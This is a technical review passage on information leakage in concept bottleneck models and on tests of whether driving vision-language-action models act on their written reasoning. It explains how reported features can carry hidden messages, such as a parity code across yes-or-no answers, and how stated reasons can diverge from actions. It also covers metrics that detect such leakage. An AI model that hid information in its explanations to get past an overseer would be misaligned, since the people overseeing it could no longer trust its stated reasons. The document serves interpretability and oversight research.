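Suppose every image shows a street with a coin in one corner. The coin shows heads in half of the images, whether or not there is a pedestrian. The system has to output "heads" or "tails", but the only feature in its bottleneck is "pedestrian present". A policy that reads the true value of that feature can achieve at most 50% accuracy.

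After training, g reports these scores:

| | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| No pedestrian | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, g is right about the pedestrian in every image. But the higher score in each row always means heads, so the unrounded score reveals the coin exactly. What an overseer can see of this depends on the policy:

- A decision tree needs three thresholds, at 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. It outputs tails below 0.15, heads up to 0.5, tails up to 0.85 and heads above that. A careful reader may wonder why the answer changes three times as a pedestrian becomes more likely.
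- A rule with one threshold, "heads if the score is above 0.15", is right 75% of the time. It is harder to spot because a low threshold can be a sensible precaution, as in the cautious stop rule.
- A neural network can learn the same four bands as the tree and be right every time, with no thresholds for anyone to read.
- If developers round the scores first, every policy falls to 50%.

Correcting the feature has the same effect as rounding. If an overseer replaces each score with the true 1 or 0, the tree outputs heads for every pedestrian and tails for every empty road, and is right half the time. The x-ray model that Koh and colleagues trained with a λ of 0.01 had a milder form of this problem, since its error rose when it received the true features.

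Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a suspicious threshold of this kind in a tree that identifies birds. They fitted the tree to true yes-or-no features, then let each leaf split further on g's scores. Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers shared a leaf because the true features could not separate them. The extended tree separated them by whether the score for "solid breast pattern" was below 70%, although both species had the same true value for that feature. The scores may reflect a real difference between the birds, but the feature's name doesn't explain that difference.

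### One feature that does the work of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues reported early evidence of leakage in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They rebuilt the x-ray model with only one feature in the bottleneck, trying each of the ten clinical features in turn. For comparison, they gave a policy the true value of the same feature. These are the typical errors in the severity grade:

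| What the policy receives | One feature (lowest to highest error) | All ten features |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Reported values, independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Reported values, sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Reported values, joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, the reported score for bone spurs was almost as useful as all ten reported features together, and much more useful than their true value. The score must therefore have carried information about more than bone spurs.

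Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the other two schemes performed about as well as the true values. But sequential training gave a slightly lower error than the true values for nine of the ten features and the same error for the tenth, so some leakage may occur even when g never trains on the task.

Margeloiu and colleagues also made importance maps for the bird model. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the legs, even in images where the model reported these features correctly. This happened with both joint and independent training. The labels are a plausible cause, because every bird of a species had the same feature values in the training data. A network that recognizes the species from the bird's head can report the leg colour without using the legs. They caution that importance maps may not be suited to this kind of model.

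### Why joint training rewards leakage

Joint training minimizes λ·L_concept + L_task, and the coin example shows why leakage lowers this sum. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives the right answer. If g reports 0.9 for every pedestrian and 0.1 for every empty road, L_concept is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The policy can only guess the coin, so L_task is ln 2, or 0.693.

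With the leaking scores, half of the reports are less confident. L_concept rises to 0.164, the average of 0.105 and 0.223, while L_task can fall to zero. Leakage therefore adds 0.059λ to the total loss and removes 0.693, so it lowers the total whenever λ is below about 11.8. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds in their main models.

A larger λ does not remove the incentive to leak, because g can use a smaller gap between scores. If g scores a pedestrian 0.90 or 0.89 and an empty road 0.11 or 0.10, leakage lowers the total for any λ up to about 124. A large λ still helps in practice, because the gap must be large enough for f to learn to use it.

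Ragkousis and Parbhoo's results follow this pattern. They described handwritten digits by features such as thickness, length and slant, which are not enough to identify the digit. A tree using yes-or-no features was right 47.2% of the time. When they refined the tree's answers with scores from a jointly trained g, its accuracy was 83.2% with λ at 0.1, 67.3% with λ at 1 and 50.7% with λ at 100.

Leakage can improve accuracy more when the bottleneck lacks features the task needs. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) created a task of predicting whether at least two of three independent random numbers are positive. The bottleneck had features for the signs of only the first two numbers. If those signs agree, they determine the answer, and otherwise it depends on the third number. The true features therefore allow 75% accuracy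 at best, but the jointly trained model exceeded 90%.

It did so because the first two scores also carried information about the third number. Mahinpei and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Each score predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding a spare, unlabelled unit to hold the missing feature only reduced this to about 0.69.

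In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect on bird identification. They counted the features as correct only if all 112 were right at once:

| Bird model | All features right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft features, joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft features, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft features, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
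| Hard features | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard features, predicted one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

At the lowest λ, the model almost never got every feature right, but it still identified most of the birds. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 is more worrying for oversight, because it raised species accuracy by seven points but barely changed feature accuracy. An overseer who tracked only feature accuracy would have missed the change.

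The model in the last row predicts each feature from the image and the features it has already predicted, so it can learn that some features, such as fur and scales, never occur together. With this change, hard features came within a point of the best soft ones. When Havasi and colleagues corrected the features, this model improved, while the soft joint models got worse. But the hard models used a small neural network as f, while the soft ones used a weighted sum, so the hard models' accuracy came partly from a less readable policy.

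### Leakage without an incentive

Features can still carry information beyond their names under sequential training, where g learns them before it has any contact with the task. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using the features "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both features was always 0. Then they trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only g's scores for the two features. It should have been right 50% of the time but reached 69%.

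A network's score for "4" depends on how far an image is from the boundary the network has learned between "4" and "not 4". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it may get a slightly higher score, even though both scores round to zero. Sorting the images by score therefore groups them roughly by shape.

Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied. That direction alone separated odd from even digits 86% of the time. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also reports leakage from empty features of this kind.

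Leakage therefore persists under sequential training, even though the training no longer rewards it. Making the features uncorrelated does not remove it either, because uncorrelated quantities can still contain a lot of information about each other. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model with this constraint and could still predict each feature from the parts of the network assigned to the others.

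### Codes made of yes-or-no features

Rounding destroys the coin's message in a single score, but several hard features together can still carry one. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this with features that had no human meaning. If each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, a random flat boundary divides the images into two groups. Each feature recorded which side of one such boundary an image was on. The task was to separate odd from even digits among 0, 1, 6 and 7:

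| Number of random features | Accuracy with hard features | Accuracy with soft features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Each feature gives little information about an image, but together the features narrow down where the image lies. This need not be leakage, because the features' true values already contain that information. But the effect on an overseer is similar, since she cannot learn from the features' names why their combination predicts the answer.

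Hard features can also leak information through errors that look deliberate. Suppose a bird photograph contains the coin, and g reports 112 yes-or-no features. It could report an odd number of "yes" answers for heads and an even number for tails. The true features already have the right parity in half of the images, and g can fix the rest by changing one answer in each. On average, one answer in 224 would be wrong, or about 0.4%, compared with more than 3% in the bird models of Koh and colleagues.

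This code shows that even very high feature accuracy cannot rule out a hidden message, but it is an extreme case. To read it, f would have to compute whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, which a weighted sum or a short tree cannot do. Developers who use hard features also usually train g and f separately, so training does not push g to learn the code.

In practice, hard features seem to leak much less than soft ones. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test that shuffled the feature labels, which should make the features useless for the task. A model with hard features scored at or near chance, but a "label-free" model, whose features do not come from human labels, was almost as accurate as before the shuffling.

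Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to prevent codes by replacing the learned policy with a fixed table that lists which features count towards each class. The system adds up the scores of those features. Irrelevant features can then have no secret meaning in f, and anyone can read the table. However, Sun and colleagues train g on the correct class as well as the features, so g could identify the class first and then output the features that the table lists for it, which would make the explanation circular.

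### What a side channel lets through

Some designers add a bypass to the bottleneck, also called a side channel or residual connection. It passes unnamed values z to f, so the decision becomes a = f(ĉ, z). In the coin example, z could be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and "pedestrian present" would no longer have to carry the message.

Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of 100 unnamed yes-or-no values to their bird model and trained it with only some of the named features. With the side channel on, the model matched the accuracy of a leaking soft model. They could turn the side channel off by replacing its values with a guess based on the named features, and accuracy then fell to that of a hard model without a side channel. Correcting named features still worked well, even though Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel might make such corrections useless.

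A side channel is more transparent than leakage because an overseer knows that the unnamed values exist and can test the system without them, though she still cannot read them. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a weighted sum that relies entirely on one unnamed value containing the answer. The overseer can read this policy in full, but she learns only that the answer came from the side channel.

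Debot and Marra found a less extreme case in a model that judged whether celebrities in photographs were young. Many of its largest weights were on unnamed values from the side channel. They then added a training penalty for answers that changed when the side channel was switched off. The largest weights moved to named features such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, so the original model had relied on the side channel far more than necessary.

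A simpler policy can make this reliance worse. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. The switch positions determine whether the lamp is on, but a weighted sum with one cutoff cannot compute this from them. If the model has a side channel, g can compute "first up, second down" and "first down, second up" and pass both results to f, which only has to add them. The policy then looks simple because the reasoning happens in g, where nobody can read it.

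Debot and Marra asked models to add two handwritten digits. The digits are all the task needs, but models with weighted-sum policies were accurate only when they relied on the side channel. An overseer who insists on the simplest possible policy may therefore cause more of the decision to be made in the perception module. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some extra information is worth accepting when the list of features is incomplete.

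### No limit on what a feature holds

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. Training requires each internal value to contain enough information to predict its feature, but allows it to contain other information too. In the worst case, one value could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. The leaking pedestrian score uses only its first decimal place, and more digits could carry more information.

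Let zⱼ now be the internal value behind feature cⱼ, and let I be mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Ordinary training increases I(zⱼ; cⱼ). The proposed fix, the *minimal concept bottleneck model*, also reduces I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information zⱼ contains about the image x beyond the feature's true value.

For a yes-or-no feature, the fix sets a target internal value of +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no" and penalizes the squared distance from that target. A weight, γ (gamma), sets the strength of the penalty. In the coin example, scores of 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to internal values of about 2.2 and 1.4 under the usual conversion. The penalty pulls both towards 3, which shrinks the gap that revealed the coin. The fix also adds random noise to the internal values, which makes small differences harder to detect.

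Almudévar and colleagues tested this on images of objects in which the task was to identify an object's shape. The named features gave little information about the shape, and all of the bottleneck models predicted those features perfectly. The last column gives the share of uncertainty about the object's horizontal position, which was not a named feature, that the internal values removed:

| Model | Shape right | Uncertainty about position removed |
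|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 35.0% |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 99.9% | 28.1% |
| Hard features, predicted one after another | 24.2% | 28.2% |
| Minimal bottleneck, low γ | 92.7% | 10.7% |
| Minimal bottleneck, high γ | 24.9% | 0.0% |

The ordinary bottleneck barely restricted the model, which identified nearly every shape even though the named features supported only about 25% accuracy. The strong penalty removed the extra information, and the model's accuracy fell to the level the named features could support.

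The hard model is an exception to the paper's title. Its internal values held as much extra information as the ordinary bottleneck's, but rounding kept nearly all of it from reaching f. What reaches the policy matters more to an overseer than what g holds internally, and on this task rounding protected her about as well as the strong penalty did.

The penalty was much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, even the high setting reduced the extra information only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. They could measure what remained because they had labels for the properties they left out of the bottleneck, but developers of real systems usually lack such labels.

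## Measuring leakage and deciding when it matters

As the coin example showed, features can be right every time and still leak information. Researchers have therefore developed tests for leakage, most of which compare what the reported features reveal about the answer with what the true features reveal. Each test misses some kinds of leakage, and researchers disagree about how serious leakage is when a test detects it.

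### Two leakage scores

The most developed scores use two measures from information theory. *Entropy*, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable takes its values with probabilities p, H is the sum of −p × log₂ p over those values. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits because it is easier to predict. Mutual information, the measure I from the previous section, is how many bits of uncertainty about one variable are removed by learning another.

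Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a *concepts-task leakage* (CTL) score. It measures how much more a reported feature ĉᵢ reveals about the correct output y than the true feature cᵢ does:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the coin example, y is the coin, so H(y) is 1 bit. Knowing the true value of "pedestrian present" doesn't help predict the coin, but the reported score determines it exactly, so the CTL score is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum. If g reported 0.9 or 0.8 for pedestrians but always 0.1 for an empty road, the reported score would determine the coin in only half of the images, and the CTL score would be 0.5.

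The *interconcept leakage* (ICL) score does the same for a pair of features. It measures how much more the reported features reveal about each other than the true ones do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Suppose pedestrians and red lights occur independently, each in half of the images. g's red-light score is 1 when the light is red and 0 otherwise. When the light is red, its pedestrian score is 0.9 for images with a pedestrian and 0.2 for images without one. Otherwise, those scores are 0.8 and 0.1. The pedestrian score then has four equally likely values, or 2 bits of entropy, and it fully determines the red-light score, which has 1 bit. The ICL score is 1 / √(2 × 1), or about 0.71.

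Averaging these scores over all features can hide a serious leak. If one of 112 bird features gives away the answer and the others leak nothing, the average CTL score is only 0.009. Parisini and colleagues found that some features leaked much more than others, so an overseer should ask for each feature's score. She can also use those scores to identify features that are risky to correct.

### Perfect accuracy with and without leakage

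To check the leakage scores, Parisini and colleagues compared them with an *intervention score*. This is the accuracy of a fresh policy trained on the true features minus the accuracy of the model's own policy when given those same features. A score of zero means that the model's policy uses the true features as well as the fresh policy does.

They then picked pairs of models with almost the same accuracy. Some passed probabilities to f, and others passed the raw, unbounded numbers that a network converts into probabilities.

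| Task | What f receives | Features right | Answers right | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of three numbers | probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| Signs of three numbers | raw scores, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| Flat shapes | raw scores, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| Flat shapes | raw scores, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| Objects in a room | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
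| Objects in a room | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

Both models in the last pair sorted images of objects into 12 classes using six yes-or-no features, and both got essentially every feature and class right. But when the model with the lower λ received the true features instead of g's scores, its accuracy fell from 100% to about 33%. Since g was already right about essentially every feature, the true values were nearly always the same as g's scores after rounding, so the policy must have relied on the exact size of the scores.

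An overseer who saw only the accuracy figures would have no reason to prefer either model in a pair, but the leakage scores identified the worse model in all three pairs.

The intervention score can miss leakage when the true features don't contain enough information for the task. In the coin example, a fresh policy trained on the true feature is right half the time, and so is the leaking model's policy when it receives the true feature. The intervention score is therefore 0, even though the model's success depends entirely on leakage. In such cases, it is better to use the drop in the model's own accuracy, which here falls from 100% to 50%.

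### How well the scores predict trouble

Parisini and colleagues also trained many models on each of eight versions of their tasks and calculated the correlation between each leakage score and the intervention score. They included an older measure from 2023, the oracle impurity score. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Task | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
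| Three numbers, weakly related | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Three numbers, strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, unrelated features | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, related features | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Objects in a room, unrelated features | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Objects in a room, related features | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

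The CTL score did better than the older measure on all eight tasks, and the ICL score did better on five. The results were weakest on the skin lesion task, where the models judged from medical photographs whether a lesion was malignant. On this task, the CTL score had a correlation of 0.49 with the intervention score, so it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. The ICL correlation was not statistically significant on this task or on two of the synthetic tasks. These scores can help developers choose between models, but on a medical task like this one, a low score is weak evidence that corrections will work.

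To calculate the oracle impurity score, researchers train a small network for each pair of features to predict the true value of one from the reported value of the other. They then compare its success with how well the other feature's true value predicts the same thing. The calculation doesn't involve the task, so the score cannot detect the leaked coin. The score also varies a lot between repeated calculations on the same model. Worst of all, Parisini and colleagues found that independently trained models with hard features scored about as high as models with serious leakage, even though the hard models' CTL and ICL scores were close to zero, as they should be.

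### What raises and lowers leakage

With a usable measure, Parisini and colleagues could test the suspected causes of leakage one at a time:

| Change to the design | Effect on the leakage scores |
|---|---|
| Hard features, with g and f trained independently | close to zero |
| Higher λ | lower at first, then level |
| Probabilities instead of raw scores | lower minimum |
| Complete list of features instead of a partial one | lower in 14 of 15 comparisons |
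| Task that a weighted-sum policy can compute | lower in 7 of 9 comparisons |

Raising λ, which penalizes wrong features more heavily, never removed leakage completely, and values above about 10 could do harm. At those values, only three of five training runs on the three-number task reached 90% accuracy, and leakage on the room images rose again.

Features that could carry more information leaked more. When the true feature is only a yes or no, a raw score can carry far more information than the feature requires, and training uses the extra capacity to help with the task. Raising λ also reduced leakage less in models that used raw scores than in those that used probabilities.

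When Parisini and colleagues removed 8 of the 18 skin-lesion features, the best accuracy a policy could reach with true features fell from 99.9% to 84.0%. Models made up for the missing features by leaking at low λ, but leaked less and became less accurate at high λ.

A weighted sum that was too simple for the task also caused leakage, because part of the calculation moved into g, as in the example of the lamp and its two switches. (One of the three tasks in this test is questionable, because a weighted sum can compute its formula, which amounts to "the third feature and at least one of the first two".) Raising λ was generally not enough to compensate, so an overseer who asks for a simpler policy should also ask developers to measure leakage again afterwards.

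Developers can check for both causes before they build g. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several policies on the true features, starting with a weighted sum. If only the more flexible policies are accurate, the weighted sum is too simple. If none is accurate, the list of features is probably incomplete.

### Other ways to test for leakage

The CTL score compares amounts of information without checking whether it is the same information. If a true feature settles the answer in half of all cases, and the reported feature settles it in a different half, the score is zero. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by measuring what the reported features add for someone who already knows all the true ones:

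I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The leakage estimate uses two classifiers, one that predicts the answer from the true features and another that predicts it from both the true and reported features. In the coin example, adding the reported features reduces the uncertainty about the answer from 1 bit to 0, so the leakage is 1 bit.

This measure uses all the features together, so in principle it also covers codes that no single feature reveals, such as whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. In practice, the classifier would have to learn the code.

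Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage, and the estimates fell as leakage fell in nearly every setting. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the most reliable results. Some estimates were negative, although the true amount of information can't be, so a result near zero doesn't prove there is no leakage.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as *surplus accuracy*, which is the model's accuracy minus the highest accuracy possible with the true features. The coin model has a surplus of 50 percentage points. This measure is easy to understand, but it misses leakage that doesn't push accuracy above that limit. Both room models with perfect accuracy have a surplus of zero, including the one that failed when it received the true features.

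They report reducing leakage by specifying in advance which features may influence which answers. In a model that identifies clothing, for example, the answer "T-shirt" may depend on the feature "tops" but not on "shoes". This stops f from using a message encoded in an irrelevant feature, but a relevant feature can still contain one.

A test with rounded scores needs no feature labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained models to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. When people had defined the features correctly, replacing all of a standard model's features with their true values raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. When a vision-language model had supplied the labels, the same kind of replacement lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

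To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the scores with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount, even though the rounding changed none of the answers. They conclude that the models had relied on leakage.

An overseer could run this test on a system already in use by rounding the scores and counting how often the action changes. But a changed action doesn't prove leakage, because rounding also removes genuine uncertainty. Under the cautious stop rule, the car brakes at a pedestrian score of 0.03, but it would drive on if that score were rounded to 0. The overseer would need to examine some of the changed actions to tell leakage from genuine uncertainty.

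Finally, developers can retrain a model on shuffled feature labels and see whether its accuracy falls to chance. In November 2026, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reported this test on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, where chance is 1%. A model with hard features scored 1.0%, and one that uses random scores to represent relationships between features scored 5.0%. The "label-free" model scored 65.3%, about the same as its 64.8% with the correct labels, so its accuracy evidently hardly depended on what its features were named.

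This is a good test of a design, but it involves training a new model, so it can't measure leakage in the model an overseer already has.

| Test | Result in the coin example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CTL score | 1 | codes spread over several features |
| Information added to the true features | 1 bit | codes that the classifier cannot learn |
| Surplus accuracy | 50 points | leakage that adds no accuracy beyond the limit |
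| Replacing scores with true values | accuracy falls from 100% to 50% | leakage that survives the replacement |
| Rounding the scores | accuracy falls from 100% to 50% | codes made of yes-or-no features |

None of these tests detects features with swapped meanings. Suppose pedestrians and red lights are equally common, and g reports each as the other. Both features are as informative about "stop" as they should be, so the CTL score is zero. Rounding the feature scores or replacing them with true values doesn't change the action. An overseer needs a confusion matrix to find this fault.

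### The case for allowing some leakage

Parisini and colleagues conclude that a task is not suited to a concept bottleneck if its list of features is incomplete and developers can't get more labels. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that this would rule out most real tasks, because developers can rarely foresee every feature they will need and people expect a model to be accurate above all. On this view, developers should aim to control leakage rather than eliminate it.

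Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions, which treat each feature's internal representation as having a part that a correction changes and a part that it leaves alone:

- *Sufficiency:* the parts that corrections leave alone contain everything the image reveals about the answer beyond the true features.
- *Localization:* what a feature itself contributes to the answer is in the part that a correction changes.

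A side channel that contains the coin meets both conditions, but a pedestrian score that contains it doesn't, because correcting the score erases the coin.

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by adding a term to the training objective that penalizes error in the final answer when every named feature is set to its true value. This trains f to combine correct features with whatever else it receives. Minimizing this error provably achieves sufficiency if corrections are already localized and f is flexible enough. Localization has no such guarantee. The argument for it is that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a feature where it already is should be simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

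The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 bird features and compared two models. One was trained independently, with no side channel, and identified 47.6% of the birds. The other had a side channel of 500 unnamed values and the extra training term, and it identified 73.3%. The named features were almost equally accurate in both models. The second model also responded well to corrections, whereas models with large side channels but no extra term barely responded to them.

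Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the policies, which were weighted sums. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights for each species were on the same features in both models. The average was 4.45 for two independent models that differed only in their random starting points, and 2.01 for an independent model and a side-channel model without the extra term. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that people who consider the independent model interpretable have no clear reason to deny that the other is too.

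The extra term also helped on four other tasks, but mainly in models where corrections left the leaked information intact. When only 9 of 85 features were used on a set of animal photographs, models that leaked through ordinary scores started out more accurate than the independent model but got worse as people corrected them.

### What good corrections leave unexplained

These experiments show that leakage need not make a model inaccurate or hard to correct. They give weaker evidence on whether leakage was necessary. When Parisini and colleagues gave a neural-network policy the true values of 22 bird features, apparently from the same reduced task, it identified 83.6% of the birds. Much of the independent model's poor performance may therefore come from errors in g and the limits of a weighted sum, and developers could address both without leakage.

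Comparing weights gives even weaker evidence about the reasons for an answer. Suppose five named features each have a weight of 2 and 500 unnamed values each have a weight of 0.1. The named features can add at most 10 to the total, while the unnamed values add 50 if each of them is 1. An overseer who read only the largest weights would miss most of what determined the answer.

Parisini and colleagues show a similar problem with corrections in *concept embedding models*. In these models, g produces two lists of numbers for each feature, one for "present" and one for "absent", and f receives a mix of the two, weighted by the feature's score. Correcting the feature gives f just one of the lists. But g computed both lists from the image, so either can contain information about the answer that has nothing to do with the feature.

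Such models can have an intervention score of zero despite severe leakage. On the bird task, removing up to 90% of the named features hardly changes their accuracy, which suggests that most of the information reaches f by other means. A bad response to corrections is strong evidence of leakage, but a good response is not evidence against it.

Leaked information can also fail to help when conditions change. In one version of the robot task, 40% of the test robots had types of feet that were absent from training and that no named feature described. Three of the designs that Skirzyński and colleagues tested could pass extra information to f, but none of the three beat an ordinary network, even with every named feature corrected. The concept embedding model contained information about the new feet, but in a form that a policy trained on the old ones could not use reliably.

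Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the list of features is incomplete. However, an incomplete list doesn't by itself prevent a full explanation. A model with hard features and no side channel may misidentify a bird because it lacks a feature, but the reported features and the policy still fully account for its answer, which they don't in a leaky model.

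Parisini and colleagues describe a possible case of leakage in medicine. A model recommends cancer treatment using features of a tissue sample, such as a score for how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the features, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrects that score could then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the tumour's appearance.

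Espinosa Zarlenga makes a good case for controlled leakage when someone only needs accurate answers and a way to correct them. For an overseer who must know why the system acted, the form of the leakage matters. If a car stops because of information hidden in its pedestrian score, the reason in the log is false, whereas with a side channel the overseer can at least see from the log that the named features don't explain the stop.

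She can have the system calculate each action twice, with the side channel on and off, and record every case where the two results differ. When they agree, the named features are enough to produce the action. In the bird experiment, if switching off the side channel reduced accuracy to that of the independent model, the answers would differ for at least 26% of the images. Someone would have to review those cases without a stated reason for the model's answer, or the developers would have to find the missing features.

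## Vision-language models that explain their decisions in words

Many newer driving systems give the policy an even wider side channel by using sentences instead of a fixed list of features. A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images, writes a description of the scene and some reasoning, and outputs a path for the car. It might write that the car is slowing down because a pedestrian is stepping into the crosswalk, and then output a path that slows the car.

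### How written reasoning differs from a rule list

In a typical design, a vision encoder (a neural network) turns the images x into a long list of unnamed numbers, h. A language model reads h and writes the text t. A planner then works out the action from both:

x → h → t, and a = planner(t, h)

A rule list receives only the named features, so they determine the action. Here the planner also receives h, which nobody can read, and the planner may follow the text closely, loosely or not at all. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving systems, describes other models that generate both the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. Such a model could write that it will yield to a cyclist and then fail to yield.

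An overseer can also read a rule list before anyone uses the car and learn what the car will do for every combination of features. A language model writes new text for each scene, so the overseer can read its reasons only one case at a time, and the next case may not follow the same rule.

One advantage of text is that it can describe things nobody thought to put on a list, such as a mattress in the road. But it helps an overseer only if the action depends on the text and the text depends on what is in the image.

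### Changing the words

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether a driving model's actions depend on the reasoning it writes. They had four models write their reasoning, edited it, and had each model plan a path from the edited text and the original images. Some edits changed the decision stated in the text, for example from passing a truck on the right to passing it on the left. Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler.

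Any rewording can move a path slightly, so they subtracted the shift that a paraphrase with the same meaning caused. For comparison, they also measured the shift when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shift along the path in metres:

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
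| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Reversing ORION's written decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Removing AutoVLA's text had more effect than changing its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to meaning, but its largest shift was only 19% of the shift from blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras is a demanding comparison because it removes nearly all the car's information, and rewriting the decision still moved the end of the path by about 2 metres. However, deleting the text barely changed the path, so the model's own reasoning seems to add little to what the planner already gets from the images.

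Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited text matched the path. When AutoVLA wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. The test may account for part of that poor result, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane can still end up further right if the road bends right. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which studies such checks for use while driving, notes that they are difficult because the text often describes a movement relative to the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates.

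AutoVLA's text therefore matches its path well but has little effect on it. Both could have a common cause, such as the input images or the driving instruction, so agreement between text and action does not prove that the text caused the action.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that Alpamayo-1.5's path depended even less on its reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with texts that called for conflicting manoeuvres, the path did not change. They tried this on only one scene, though, so the averages from Manalu and colleagues are better evidence.

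Developers can train a model so that its stated reasoning agrees with its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward that is positive when a model's reasoning makes it more confident in its own path. This may tie the reasoning to the path, but both can still be wrong. A model that writes "the road is clear" and drives on is consistent even if there is a pedestrian ahead.

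### Changing the picture

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the text depends on the image by using an image editor to erase the object that a model had named as its reason, then running the model again. In the cases they examined, the new text never cited the missing object, which is encouraging. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would move left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same.

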